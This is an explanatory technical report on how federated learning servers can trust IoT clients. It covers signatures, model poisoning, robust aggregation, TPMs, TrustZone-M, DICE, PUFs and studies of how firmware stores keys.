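# Hardware Roots of Trust and Remote Attestation for IoT Clients in Federated Learning

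## What must a federated learning server trust about its IoT clients?

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays spread across many devices. Each participating device, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting weights, called its update, to a central server. The server averages the updates into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, 2016) named the method and proposed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too large to collect in a data centre.

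Federated learning can also use data from the Internet of Things (IoT), the network-connected meters, thermostats, lamps and factory sensors. An electricity supplier could train a demand forecast on household meters without collecting each household's hourly readings. But a meter is a far weaker computer than a phone, and it spends years in a building that the supplier does not control. The server still has to decide whether to include the meter's update in the model.

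### One round of training

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, built a prototype of such a meter. They give the server's averaging rule as

W ← W + η · Σ(O_i − W) / m

W is the list of weights, the numbers that make up the shared model, at the start of the round, and the arrow means "replace with". O_i is the list of weights that client i returns, where i runs from 1 to m, the number of clients that respond. O_i − W is therefore the change that client i's training made. Σ adds up the m changes, and dividing by m gives their average. The server's learning rate η (eta) sets how much of that average the server applies.

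If a model has a single weight, W = 0.80, and three clients return 0.90, 1.00 and 1.10, the changes are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and their average is 0.20. With η = 1, the new weight is 1.00, the mean of the three returned values. With η = 0.5, the server moves the weight half as far, to 0.90.

Over days or weeks, the client stores readings from its own sensor in a local dataset D. When a round begins, the server sends it the model weights W, a number of passes t and a local learning rate α (alpha). The client then makes t passes, each applying the update W ← W − α · ∇(W; D). The gradient ∇(W; D) is the direction in which the model's error on D grows fastest, so each update moves the weights in the opposite direction. O_i is the value of W after the last pass. In the meter prototype, D held five days of hourly readings (120 in total), and the model was a network with one layer of eight neurons.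 Five passes took about three seconds.

Federated averaging, as McMahan and colleagues published it, weights each client by its share of all the training examples, so a client with twice as much data gets twice the weight. A server that cannot look at the data must also rely on each client to report how many examples it has.

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019) described Google's production system for Android phones in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. Tens of thousands of devices may check in with the server in a given period, and the server picks a few hundred for a round. It ignores devices that report late and abandons the round if too few report. They wrote that much of the activity happens on "devices that we neither control nor have access to".

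The server cannot see a client's data, its training run or the state of its device. The missing data matter most, because with D the server could repeat the client's training from the same W, t and α and compare the result with O_i. Without D, it cannot tell whether the update came from honest training on an unusual household, from training on invented readings, or from no training at all. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates but left the problem outside the scope of their paper. Federated learning needs client identities only when someone wants to keep bad clients out. The algorithm does not use the source of an update, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send updates through an anonymity network such as Tor.

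### From microcontrollers to Linux boards

"IoT device" covers machines whose memory differs by a factor of a hundred thousand or so. Bormann (2026), in *Terminology for Constrained-Node Networks*, sorts them into classes. The document comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, and its steering group approved the text for publication in July with the IESG's *Document Action* (2026). The classes most relevant here are these (a KiB is 1,024 bytes, a MiB 1,024 KiB and a GiB 1,024 MiB):

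| Class | Working memory | Program storage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | far below 10 KiB | far below 100 KiB | ATtiny chip |
| 2 | about 50 KiB | about 250 KiB | STM32F103RC chip |
| 3 | about 100 KiB | about 500–1,000 KiB | STM32F103RG chip |
| 4 | about 300–1,000 KiB | about 1,000–2,000 KiB | STM32F745 chip |
| 10 | 16–128 MiB | 4–16 MiB | home router running OpenWRT |
| 15 | 0.5–1 GiB | ample | Raspberry Pi |

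Classes 0 to 4 are microcontrollers, single chips that usually carry their own memory and run one fixed program. Devices in Class 10 and above run a general-purpose operating system such as Linux.

Whether a microcontroller can be a client depends on the model. *FTTE* (2025), a proposal for federated learning on weak devices, assumes that such chips often have barely enough capacity to run a finished model, which makes full local training impractical. That seems right for larger models, but the meter prototype trained a tiny network on a board with 256 KB of working memory and 512 KB of storage, roughly between Class 3 and Class 4. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (Ellis, 2026) reports training a small three-category image classifier in about nine minutes, without federation, on a single $15 to $40 board with 8 MB of added memory. Linux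 boards have much more memory. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) reports a federated activity-recognition test on a Raspberry Pi 5 in which a memory-saving training method completed all 120 rounds with a limit of 472 MiB per client.

The more important difference for security is how the hardware separates one piece of software from another. Processors that run Linux have a memory management unit, which gives each program its own view of memory, so a flaw in one program does not by itself expose another's memory. Microcontrollers typically lack this unit. Some have a simpler memory protection unit, which can restrict access to regions of memory if the firmware sets it up, and others have neither. On a chip with neither, a single flaw in the code that reads network messages can expose everything on the chip, including the training data and the key that identifies the client. A Linux board isolates programs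 better but also runs far more software, and an attacker who gains administrator rights bypasses most of that isolation at once.

A device's memory size is a poor indicator of how well it protects a key. Bormann rates isolation and "secret shielding" on scales separate from the memory classes. The shielding scale is still crude, with one level for no hardware support, a catch-all level for some support, and a top level that no existing hardware reaches. A cheap microcontroller with TrustZone-M, Arm's hardware-isolated area for trusted code on such chips, may protect its key better than a Linux board that keeps the key in a file.

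### What a signature proves

Three cryptographic tools let a server check where an update came from. The simplest is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, requires that it be infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. If one weight in an update changes, so does the hash. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who alters an update can compute a new hash for it.

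A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key that the client and server share. The client computes a short tag from the key and the update, and the server recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. A digital signature does a similar job with a pair of keys. The client signs the update with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

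MACs are faster than signatures. On the meter board, the prototype's protocol took 0.67 seconds with a MAC, about one second with a conventional signature and about 20 seconds with a signature meant to withstand quantum computers. However, the server holds a copy of every MAC key, so a break-in there can expose the keys of the whole fleet. With signatures, the server stores only public keys.

Suppose a client signs O_i together with the round number. The server checks the signature using the client's public key, the message and the signature itself. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these numbers. The check does not use the dataset D, the training run or the state of the device, so an update made from invented readings passes as easily as an honest one.

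To conclude from a valid signature that client 17 signed an update, the server must assume that client 17's private key has never left the device. NIST states that the security of a signature scheme depends on keeping private keys secret. *Decentralised Trust and Security Mechanisms for IoT Networks at the Edge*, a review by Uz Zaman, Miraz and Ali (2026), distinguishes three kinds of trust: identity trust concerns whether a device is genuine, data trust whether its information is reliable, and behavioural trust whether its past conduct looks normal. A signature can be evidence only of identity trust, and only while the key remains on the device. A valid but malicious update is one that passes the server's authentication checks but was made to harm the model.

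### Poisoning, and what the server can do about it

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through what clients contribute. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the training data but lets the training program run as usual, so O_i is computed correctly from a false D. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general or to plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses.

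The plain average offers little resistance. Say five clients return 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 for some weight. The mean is 10.8, a value that none of the four sensible clients would recognise as close to their own. Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the pull of outliers:

- The median takes the middle value for each weight separately, here 1.0.
- The trimmed mean drops a set number of the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest; with one dropped at each end, the result here is about 1.03.
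- Krum compares whole updates: with m clients of which f may be malicious, it adds up each update's squared distances to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the single update with the smallest total.

An entry of 50 among ones is easy to spot, but real attackers can send updates closer to the rest, and in federated learning even honest updates vary widely. Data are called non-IID when different sources do not draw from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of federated learning, so the error that one client measures on its own data may be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error over everyone's. For example, a household that charges a car at night will honestly push a demand forecast in a different direction from its neighbours. If the server rejects every update that lies far from the rest, it loses the information in that household's data, but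 if it tolerates such updates, it also leaves room for a malicious one of the same size.

FedProx, a variant of federated averaging, can narrow the spread among client updates by adding a term to each client's training that holds its weights closer to the shared model. Honest clients will apply this term, which helps the average converge, but a compromised client can skip it, so FedProx does not constrain an attacker.

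Robust rules also fail once too many clients are malicious. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes point out that these rules need authentication, because otherwise one malicious device could impersonate others and exceed the number of bad clients that the rule can tolerate. The rules therefore depend on how well the authentication keys are protected.

Protecting clients' privacy can make their updates harder to check. An update can leak information about the data behind it, so some systems use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but nothing about any single one. In the usual design, pairs of clients agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total. Google's system has this option, and Bonawitz and colleagues describe individual updates under it as "uninspectable". The server then can't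 use the median or Krum, because both need individual updates. Cryptographers have designed protocols that run some checks on hidden updates, but these require extra resources, which are scarce on a microcontroller.

### Three attackers and a root of trust

How much a protected key helps depends on where the attacker is. An attacker on the network can read, change, replay or drop messages. Encryption prevents it from reading them, a signature or MAC exposes changes, and a counter or round number inside the signed message exposes replays. The attacker can still keep chosen clients out of a round by dropping their messages, but without a key it cannot produce an update the server would accept.

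A software adversary controls the device's ordinary software, typically after exploiting a programming error remotely, but does not tamper with the hardware. This attacker can falsify readings, rewrite the training program or replace its output. The attacker can also copy a key stored in ordinary memory and use it elsewhere, which is called key extraction. If hardware keeps the key out of reach, the attacker may still get the device to sign a false update, which is called key misuse. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes note that operators often deploy thousands of identical devices, so one flaw exposes all of them.

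A physical adversary has possession of the device and can probe or disturb its chips. This kind of attack is slower and must be repeated for each device, but meters and sensors are installed where owners and passers-by can reach them. The security argument for the meter prototype excludes this attacker, and the paper suggests robust aggregation as a partial defense.

An attacker can sometimes manipulate the model without holding any of these positions, and no key or chip addresses that. For example, someone can feed false data to a properly working thermostat by holding a heater near it, and Bonawitz and colleagues mention "content farms" that could use uncompromised phones to steer a model.

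Any defence against the software adversary has to begin with something on the device that the attacker cannot change. Suppose the firmware hashes the training program before each round and reports the result. An attacker who controls the firmware can make it report the expected hash. A second program could check the firmware, but that program would then need checking too. The root of trust ends this chain of checks. It is a small part of the device that everyone assumes behaves correctly, and all other checks depend on it. The international standard ISO/IEC 11889, in the wording of the glossary entry *root of trust*, defines it as a component that must always behave as expected "because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The server therefore has to assume that the root works, since no test available to it would reveal a faulty one.

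That is a good reason to keep the root small and hard to alter. According to NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), designers put many roots of trust in hardware so that malware cannot tamper with their functions. One such function is storing keys away from system software, according to *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?*, an explainer from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, a standardised security processor. A root of trust can also support remote attestation, in which a device sends a remote party signed evidence about its hardware and software. Google's phones used Android's attestation to keep out fake devices and apps, and Bonawitz and colleagues credited it with "some protection" against data poisoning by compromised devices. If an IoT client has no such protected part, the server has to trust all of the software that can reach the key.

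## Which hardware can protect a device key, and why do cheap devices often lack it?

Five kinds of hardware can help keep a client's key away from its ordinary software: a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a secure element, TrustZone-M, DICE (the Trusted Computing Group's Device Identifier Composition Engine) and a physically unclonable function. An ordinary signature already protects against an attacker who is only on the network, so this hardware matters when an attacker controls the device's software or has physical access to the device.

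### Keys on a separate chip

The most direct way to protect a device key is to store it on a second chip. The main processor sends commands to that chip over a few wires and receives results, but no command returns the private key.

A TPM is the standardised version. The device's software can ask it to create a key pair, sign a hash or encrypt a small piece of data. It can also record which software the device started. During start-up, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM combines it with the value already in one of its registers:

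new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Software can add to a register this way but cannot set it to a chosen value, so malware that loads during start-up leaves a trace it cannot erase before the next restart. When a server requests evidence, the TPM signs the register values with an attestation key bound to the hardware, as Shepherd, Markantonakis and Jaloyan explain in *LIRA-V* (2021). The maker can also tie a signing key to the expected register values, so the key works only after a normal start-up.

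A secure element generates keys, signs and encrypts, but typically doesn't record which software the device started. *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019) calls this kind of part a "security controller" and mentions smart cards and cash machines as earlier uses. The people who handle a bank card might profit from attacking it, so its chip has to withstand physical attacks. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Study on Hardware Attacks against Microcontrollers*, some security controllers have built-in protection against such attacks, and independent laboratories assess that protection. Makers of ordinary microcontrollers often leave hardware attacks out of their threat model.

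Neither chip prevents misuse of the key. An attacker who controls a meter's firmware can make the chip sign false updates for as long as that control lasts, but only through that meter. Tying the key to a TPM's registers helps only if the attacker changed something that the device measures at start-up. An attacker who takes over a running program through a memory error changes none of the measured files and can still use the key.

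### TrustZone-M: a protected area on the main chip

TrustZone-M needs no second chip. It divides an Arm microcontroller's memory and peripherals between a Secure World and a Non-Secure World, and the hardware blocks less trusted software from the Secure World, as *ASSURED* (2018) explains. The key and the code that uses it are in Secure memory. The network code and most of the application run in the Non-Secure World and can enter the Secure World only at entry points that the firmware's developer has marked. One entry point might accept a hash and return a signature, but none should return the key.

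The maker of a TPM or secure element fixes the commands it accepts, whereas developers write their own for TrustZone-M. The Secure World can therefore do more than sign the data it receives. For instance, it could read the sensor itself, and the meter prototype by Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes uses it to protect the training as well as the key.

But that freedom means the server must trust all the code in the Secure World. In *SoK*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) surveyed the security of Arm's Cortex-M family, the most widely used 32-bit microcontrollers in IoT devices. They point out that TrustZone-M provides only one isolated environment, which all trusted services share. Its reference software, Trusted Firmware-M, has more than 117,000 lines of code, and an error in any of them might expose the key. TrustZone-M also lacks a hardware function for signing reports about the device's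 state, so attestation depends on software in the Secure World.

TrustZone-M defends against a software attacker who has taken over the Non-Secure World. It does not encrypt Secure memory, and Tan and colleagues list published attacks in which people with physical access extracted secrets from it.

Some chips offer narrower protection through a hardware block that only produces signatures. *RTFM* (Baldrian and Hallett, 2024), a review of nine IoT development platforms, reproduces part of a data sheet from the chip maker Espressif that describes one such block. The private key is encrypted in ordinary storage, and the hardware derives the decryption key from a secret in one-time-programmable fuses. An attacker who copies the storage therefore can't decrypt the private key without the original chip, although software on the chip can still request signatures.

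### DICE: a key that depends on the firmware

A TPM records which software started on a device and reports it later, while DICE derives the device's key partly from a measurement of that software. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) is meant for designers working without a TPM.

Each chip has a unique device secret (UDS), which only the DICE code can read. After every reset, the device goes through four steps:

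1. The DICE code, often in read-only memory, hashes the first code that will run after it, such as a bootloader.
2. It combines the UDS with that hash to produce a new secret, the compound device identifier (CDI).
3. It erases all traces of the UDS from working memory, and a hardware latch blocks access to the UDS until the next reset.
4. It passes the CDI to the first code and starts that code.

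In its simplest form, the second step is

CDI = H(UDS ‖ H(first code))

The Trusted Computing Group also allows a message authentication code with the UDS as its key, which protects the UDS better than a plain hash.

If an attacker replaces the bootloader with a malicious one, its hash changes, so step 2 produces a different CDI. Calculating the old CDI requires the UDS, and the latch has already blocked access to it. Recovering the UDS from the new CDI is infeasible because the hash function is one-way. The malicious bootloader cannot falsify its own hash either, because the DICE code computes it before the bootloader runs.

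The CDI is not yet a signing key. In the layered arrangement that *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes, the first code derives a key pair called the DeviceID from it. It then hashes the application and derives a second pair, the alias key, from the same secret and the application's hash. It uses the DeviceID private key to sign a certificate for the alias key, and it gives the application only the alias key and that certificate. The device need not store any of these keys, because the same inputs produce the same keys at every start. If the inputs change, so do the keys:

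| What differs | CDI | DeviceID | Alias key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary restart) | same | same | same |
| New application | same | same | new |
| New first code | new | new | new |
| Same firmware, another device | different | different | different |

Any change to the first code changes the DeviceID, whether it comes from a security patch or malware. After a patch, a federated learning server that identifies meters by their DeviceID will no longer recognise them, and someone has to certify the new identities. The Trusted Computing Group lets the maker decide how often the first code changes, and notes that it could be stored in read-only memory. A maker that keeps the first code small and puts the rest in the application can ship most updates without changing the DeviceID.

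With secure boot, the chip checks the maker's signature on the firmware and does not start it if the check fails. A DICE device may start altered firmware, but that firmware cannot pass for the original because it lacks the original's keys.

DICE alone does little against an attacker who exploits a flaw in the running application. The measured code has not changed, so the device has derived its usual keys, and the attacker can copy the alias private key from the application's memory. Another mechanism has to hold the key after start-up. TrustZone-M can do this, and the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) has specified the DICE Protection Environment for this purpose. In TCG's *Latest DICE specification from TCG offers interoperability and user-friendly implementation*, the chairman of its DICE group promises "isolation and protection guarantees like a TPM" for devices without one.

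To protect against physical attackers, DICE requires that nobody can read the UDS through the debug port, a connector engineers use to inspect a running chip. How well the UDS resists other probing depends on how the chip stores it.

### Physically unclonable functions

All of these designs need a secret in the chip, and the manufacturer usually writes it there. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids the need to store the secret by generating a number from the small manufacturing differences that make each chip unique.

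One common design reads some of the chip's memory cells just after power-on. Each cell tends to settle at 0 or 1 depending on its own imperfections, so the pattern varies from chip to chip but stays nearly the same on any one chip. Because a key must be identical every time, the device uses stored correction data to fix the few bits that changed, then hashes the result to produce the key.

A PUF defends against one kind of physical attack, in which someone opens a switched-off chip and reads its permanent memory, because the key is not stored there. It does not control who may use the key, though, and if the device rebuilds the key in ordinary memory, a software adversary can copy it from there. A PUF is therefore most useful inside one of the other options, for instance as the source of a UDS or of a secure element's keys. Baldrian and Hallett report that Microchip uses a PUF to generate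 a device key during manufacture, and its WFI32-IoT board supports device identity keys.

### Why cheap devices go without

The cheapest chips have little room for hardware that protects keys. *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) describes the low end of the market as 8-bit and 16-bit microcontrollers that run at 1 to 16 MHz with 1 to 64 KB of working memory, many without extensive security modules. *SoK* (2026), a study of tools for testing Cortex-M firmware, reports that microcontrollers still lack many of the security mechanisms of larger processors.

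A manufacturer can add a secure element to such a chip, but its cost is a larger share of the total for a cheap product. If the element costs 50 cents, a round figure for illustration, it adds about 3% to the cost of a $15 board but about 17% to the cost of a sensor with $3 worth of components. For a million sensors, that comes to half a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing software to use the element.

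A second chip also takes up board space and processor pins, which a coin-sized sensor may not have to spare. It draws some current even when idle, which is a concern for a device that has to run for years on one battery. TrustZone-M and DICE avoid these problems because they are part of the main chip.

Every option still needs work at the factory, because each device must have a different key. Bech (2022) notes in *DICE*, a presentation to the TrustedFirmware project's technical steering committee, that the UDS "needs to be programmed in fab", meaning at the semiconductor plant. Whoever runs that step could keep copies of the secrets, so the maker must either trust the plant or pay for equipment that generates secrets without revealing them. A PUF removes the need to inject a secret, but someone must still read out each device's public key and record which device it belongs to.

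The recorded keys need managing for as long as the devices are in service. A certificate authority has to certify them, and the operator has to replace expired certificates, revoke those of stolen devices and, with DICE, certify new identities after some firmware updates. Cloud companies sell this management as a service, but Baldrian and Hallett warn that it can become expensive for a large deployment and tie the maker to one provider.

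Many devices lack protection because they are old, even where newer chips would be affordable. Tan and colleagues cite an estimate of almost 100 billion deployed Cortex-M devices in 2021. Arm announced TrustZone for microcontrollers only in 2016, and a firmware update cannot add it to an older core such as the Cortex-M4. A maker with a working product may keep selling the same design for a decade, because a new chip means a new circuit board, rewritten firmware and perhaps repeated certification. Certification is a common concern, and 47% of embedded developers in the Eclipse Foundation's survey said they prioritized safety certifications (Rasti, 2024, *From Sustainability to Security*).

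Makers also have little commercial reason to pay for better key protection unless a large customer or a law demands it. A shopper comparing two thermostats can see their prices but not where each one keeps its key. Federated learning weakens the incentive further, because a stolen client key mainly harms the server's operator and everyone else who uses the model. *Pressure to Mitigate IoT Device Cyber Threats Mounts*, from the market-research firm ABI Research, adds that many makers lack the funding, expertise and awareness to build security in properly.

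### Hardware that is present but unused

A device may lack key protection because its chip doesn't support it or because its firmware leaves it off. A firmware update can sometimes fix the second problem but never the first.

Baldrian and Hallett looked at what the hardware offers. Their nine platforms all had a 32-bit processor, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and a development board, which excludes the simplest chips. Three other studies examined firmware from real products. Tan and colleagues gathered theirs mainly from the phone apps that deliver updates to IoT devices. Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality*, collected firmware from such apps and from makers' servers. Balgavy and Muench (2024), in *FIRMLINE*, used public collections.

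| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baldrian and Hallett | 9 development platforms | 7 supported secure boot, 7 a device identity key; 5 had a trusted execution environment |
| Tan and colleagues | 1,797 Cortex-M firmware images | 32 of the 1,458 images for Nordic chips turned on readout protection (2.2%); 24 of all images used a memory protection unit (1.3%); none had a TrustZone-M design |
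| Nino and colleagues | 2,631 Arm firmware images | 41 used a memory protection unit (1.56%); none showed signs of TrustZone |
| Balgavy and Muench | 756 Arm images without Linux | most used neither an operating system nor memory protection |

Readout protection, which stops a debugger from copying a chip's memory, is the clearest case of a switched-off feature. Nordic builds it into its chips, yet only about one firmware image in 46 turned it on. The true share may be somewhat higher, since a factory can set the protection with its own equipment and leave no trace in the firmware. With the protection off, a physical adversary can read a stored key through the debug port. Tan and colleagues report that people have found ways around several vendors' versions of the feature, so turning it on makes reading the key harder but not impossible.

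Privilege levels, which let a chip block some of its software from sensitive operations, were even rarer. In 1,787 of the 1,797 images, all the code ran with full privileges.

The absence of TrustZone-M is harder to interpret. Many of these images must come from chips without it, such as Nordic's nRF51 and nRF52 series, which use older cores. Nino and colleagues could also detect TrustZone only from code in the Secure World, and an update file may contain just the Non-Secure part. They found that some images lacked a bootloader because makers leave it out of updates. The studies therefore support the claim that TrustZone-M was uncommon in consumer products up to about 2024, but not that nobody used it.

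The samples have other weaknesses. Nordic chips account for 81% of the images that Tan and colleagues collected. Balgavy and Muench took most of their full collection from Android phones, where the firmware controls parts such as Wi-Fi chips. Devices that update through a phone app tend to be wristbands and home gadgets. I know of no reason to expect makers of electricity meters to have the same habits, so meters may be better or worse.

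Secure boot leaves fewer traces in an update file, so the evidence about its use comes from developers. In the Eclipse survey, 19% named it among their security measures, while 40% named secure communication. The survey also included developers who work with Linux, and their answers were not checked against their products. In *ABI Predicts Embedded Hardware Security Shipments to Hit 5 Billion by 2024* (2020), Cohen reported an older ABI Research estimate that less than 10% of IoT devices had hardware security of any kind.

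When a device maker doesn't use a security feature it has already paid for in a chip, poor instructions are a more likely cause than the chip's price. Of the nine manufacturers that Baldrian and Hallett reviewed, four had developer guides for secure boot and two had example code. For identity keys, five had guides and four had example code. Some of the examples contained fixed credentials or used an insecure setting by default, and a developer in a hurry may well copy them into a product.

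Developers can also do harm by turning on a security feature incorrectly. Espressif's instructions for secure boot require write protection on the fuses that hold a hash of the public key but forbid read protection. If a developer sets both, the check reads only zeros and the device does not start. A fuse cannot be reset, so one wrong setting on the production line could ruin a whole batch. Makers also have a reason to leave a debug port open, because it helps them diagnose faulty products that customers send back. Whatever the reason, many products are sold with exposed ports. *Breaking all the things* examined 24 widely sold products, including voice assistants and alarm systems, and in more than 45% of cases an exposed serial port was enough to copy the firmware.

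### Is a root of trust now affordable?

Several authors argue that cost no longer justifies leaving out hardware key protection. DICE needs only a secret, a latch and a small piece of fixed code. *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) calls DICE significantly lighter than a TPM and reports that the chip makers NXP and Microchip had already adopted it. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TCG guidance creates low-cost attestation architecture to establish trust in devices* (2022) presents it as a way to attest a device without a TPM. ABI Research's *IoT Tech Maturity Presents Attractive Opportunity for On-Device Security Solutions* finds the old complaints about complexity and cost "less convincing today". The Trusted Computing Group is promoting its own standard, and ABI Research sells reports to the industry, but Baldrian and Hallett's review supports their point, since eight of the nine boards they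 reviewed had some hardware support for basic security tasks.

Shepherd and colleagues considered TPMs and secure elements too cumbersome for microcontrollers, so they built a root of trust from features that an ordinary chip already had. Their board used RISC-V, an open processor design. At start-up, code in read-only memory marks one region of memory as execute-only, and a lock keeps that setting in place until the next reset. The signing key is written into the instructions of the signing routine inside this region. The processor can run the routine, but no software can read it, so even an attacker with full control of the ordinary software cannot copy the key. The whole system used less than 4 KB of the board's 16 KB of working memory. It does not protect against attackers who tamper with the hardware.

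The cost of the silicon is a weak reason to leave key protection out of new products, at least where the main threat is an attacker who tries to copy the key through software. TrustZone-M or an execute-only region can stop that attack without a second chip, and DICE can tie the key to the firmware. A utility that orders a million new meters is also better placed than a household to get these features, because it can require them in the contract and check that the maker has turned them on.

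The cheaper chips still require work at the factory, certificates and developers who understand the settings. A low-cost chip with TrustZone-M is no substitute for a certified secure element if attackers can take the device away and work on it for as long as they like. New chips also do not help devices already in use. If a meter's chip has none of these features, the meter's maker can protect the key only with software.

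## How far can software alone protect a stored key?

A device without protective hardware usually stores its key in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power and also holds the firmware. The maker can leave the key unprotected, encrypt it, hide it in the program code, or rely on an operating system to guard it. These options differ in how much of the device an attacker must control to read the key.

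### A key in plain flash

In the simplest arrangement, the firmware reads the key from flash whenever it needs to sign. This fails as soon as an attacker can read the flash, whether through a flaw in the running code, a debug port or a copy of the firmware.

Readout protection blocks only the debug port, and Tan and colleagues found that it does not always do so reliably. The processor has to read the key to use it, so malicious code on the same processor can read it too. Readout protection also does not protect a key included in an update file. At least 99.43% of the 3,692 distinct microcontroller images that Nino and colleagues collected were neither encrypted nor compressed, so anyone who obtained one of those files could search it.

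Device makers have often put private keys in firmware. In November 2015, SEC Consult's *House of Keys* reported more than 580 different private keys in the firmware of routers, modems, cameras and internet phones. The sample covered more than 4,000 devices from over 70 vendors, according to SecurityWeek. SEC Consult compared the keys with internet-wide scans and found at least 230 of them in active use. About 150 belonged to certificates used by 3.2 million HTTPS hosts, over 9% of all such hosts at the time. Some makers had copied a sample certificate from a chip vendor's development kit, and one such certificate was found in nearly half a million devices.

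Nine months after the problem was publicised, SEC Consult's *House Of Keys* (2016) put the number of HTTPS devices with known private keys at 4.5 million, up 40%. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, advised owners to replace the keys themselves where they could, but in most cases it knew of no practical solution.

Those counts are now a decade old. *Large-scale analysis in firmware images security using Embedded Binary Analysis Tool* (Panagiotou, 2024), a master's thesis, examined a larger and later collection of 22,548 unpacked images, most of them based on Linux. Nearly 28% contained an unencrypted private key. The newest image dates from April 2021, and Panagiotou checked that each key was valid but not whether the product used it.

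The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is limited to individual cases. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54807* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes firmware that contains the secret for validating login tokens. Anyone who obtains it gains complete access to the system. binreaper's *Born Insecure* (2026), a blog post by a lone researcher, reports keys shared across six models from one vendor, the latest with firmware built in November 2024. These cases show that the practice has continued, but not how common it is now.

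A key in a downloadable image is the same on every device that installs it. Federated learning clients each need a different key, which a factory normally writes separately, so the firmware counts are poor evidence of how well makers guard these keys. Individual keys can also be weak from the start. *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (2023) examined about 226 million device certificates that one vendor had issued over 12 years, and traced weak keys in millions of devices to poor randomness when the keys were generated. Careful storage cannot protect such a key, because an attacker may be able to work it out from public certificates without touching the device.

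### A file behind an operating system

On a Linux board, the maker can store the key in a file that only one user account may open. If an attacker takes over the device's web server and that server runs under a different account, the operating system blocks access to the file. The maker can also restrict the file to a small key service that signs on behalf of other programs, so that the training program can request a signature but cannot copy the key.

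This arrangement assumes that the attacker controls neither the administrator account nor the kernel, the core of the operating system. It also assumes that the kernel is running, because someone who removes the storage chip and reads it with another computer can ignore the file permissions.

An attacker's chance of getting that far depends partly on exploit mitigations, standard features that make programming errors harder to exploit. For example, a compiler can place a random value, called a stack canary, next to a function's return address. If an oversized input overwrites the canary, the program stops before the attacker can redirect it. *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022) examined nearly three million programs and libraries from 10,685 firmware images. It found canaries in 29.7% of them, compared with 85.3% on desktop computers. Only 5.6% of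 the firmware kernels had the equivalent protection.

Yu and colleagues attribute the missing mitigations to outdated build tools and to ready-made programs that vendors reuse across products. The hardware was rarely the cause, since they had chosen Linux devices because these usually support such mitigations. The programs showed no clear improvement over time, though newer kernels were slowly adding some mitigations.

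Panagiotou found a similar gap. Among the vendors with the most firmware in that collection, stack canary use peaked at about 40%, while a 2021 version of Ubuntu Server had canaries almost everywhere. Nearly all the programs had an older mitigation that stops the processor from running data as code. Both Linux collections end in 2021, so current products may be better. Nino and colleagues found stack canaries in three of 2,631 Arm microcontroller images. On microcontrollers, one flaw often exposes the whole chip.

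A missing stack canary doesn't create a flaw, and a device with every mitigation can still have an exploitable one. But a key stored in a file is only as safe as the software around it, and on many IoT devices that software has been easier to attack than a desktop computer's.

### Encrypted and hidden keys

A maker can encrypt the signing key under a second key or a password. This protects the signing key from someone who obtains only the encrypted file, for example from a backup, but not if the second key or password is stored nearby or is easy to guess. By trying eight passwords, some very common and others found by inspecting firmware, Panagiotou opened encrypted private keys in 393 firmware images. Some scripts that created or protected credentials contained the passwords in plain text. binreaper likewise describes the passphrases on the shared keys as trivially guessable. A longer password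 would not have helped where the start-up script contained it.

Obfuscation hides the key inside the program. A developer might scatter pieces of the key through the code, or use white-box cryptography, which merges the key with a cipher's lookup tables so that it never appears whole in memory. Either method defeats a simple search for keys in standard formats. Obfuscation relies on attackers not spending the time to work out how the code operates. This is unlikely to hold for a large fleet, because if a million meters use the same hiding method, an attacker who spends a month on one can reuse that work on the rest.

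The attacker may not need to find the key, because a copy of the complete signing routine, including its tables, can sign messages just as the device does. The developer can make the routine check the chip's serial number before signing, but an attacker who controls the software can supply the expected number.

### Restarting with nobody there

After a power cut at night, an electricity meter has to start up and rejoin the network by itself. Let S stand for everything in its storage, including the firmware, the encrypted files and any hidden constants. If the meter gets no outside help, its firmware must calculate the signing key K from S by some procedure f:

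K = f(S)

If the key is stored in flash as plaintext, f reads it. If the key is encrypted, f decrypts it, and if the key is obfuscated, f may be a long and deliberately confusing calculation. In every case, f is part of the firmware and therefore part of S, so software that controls the whole device can read S, run f and obtain K.

More layers of encryption only add steps to the attacker's calculation. The maker can encrypt K under K₂ and K₂ under K₃, but the firmware can't start decrypting unless it can read the last key in the chain without another key, and the attacker can read that key too.

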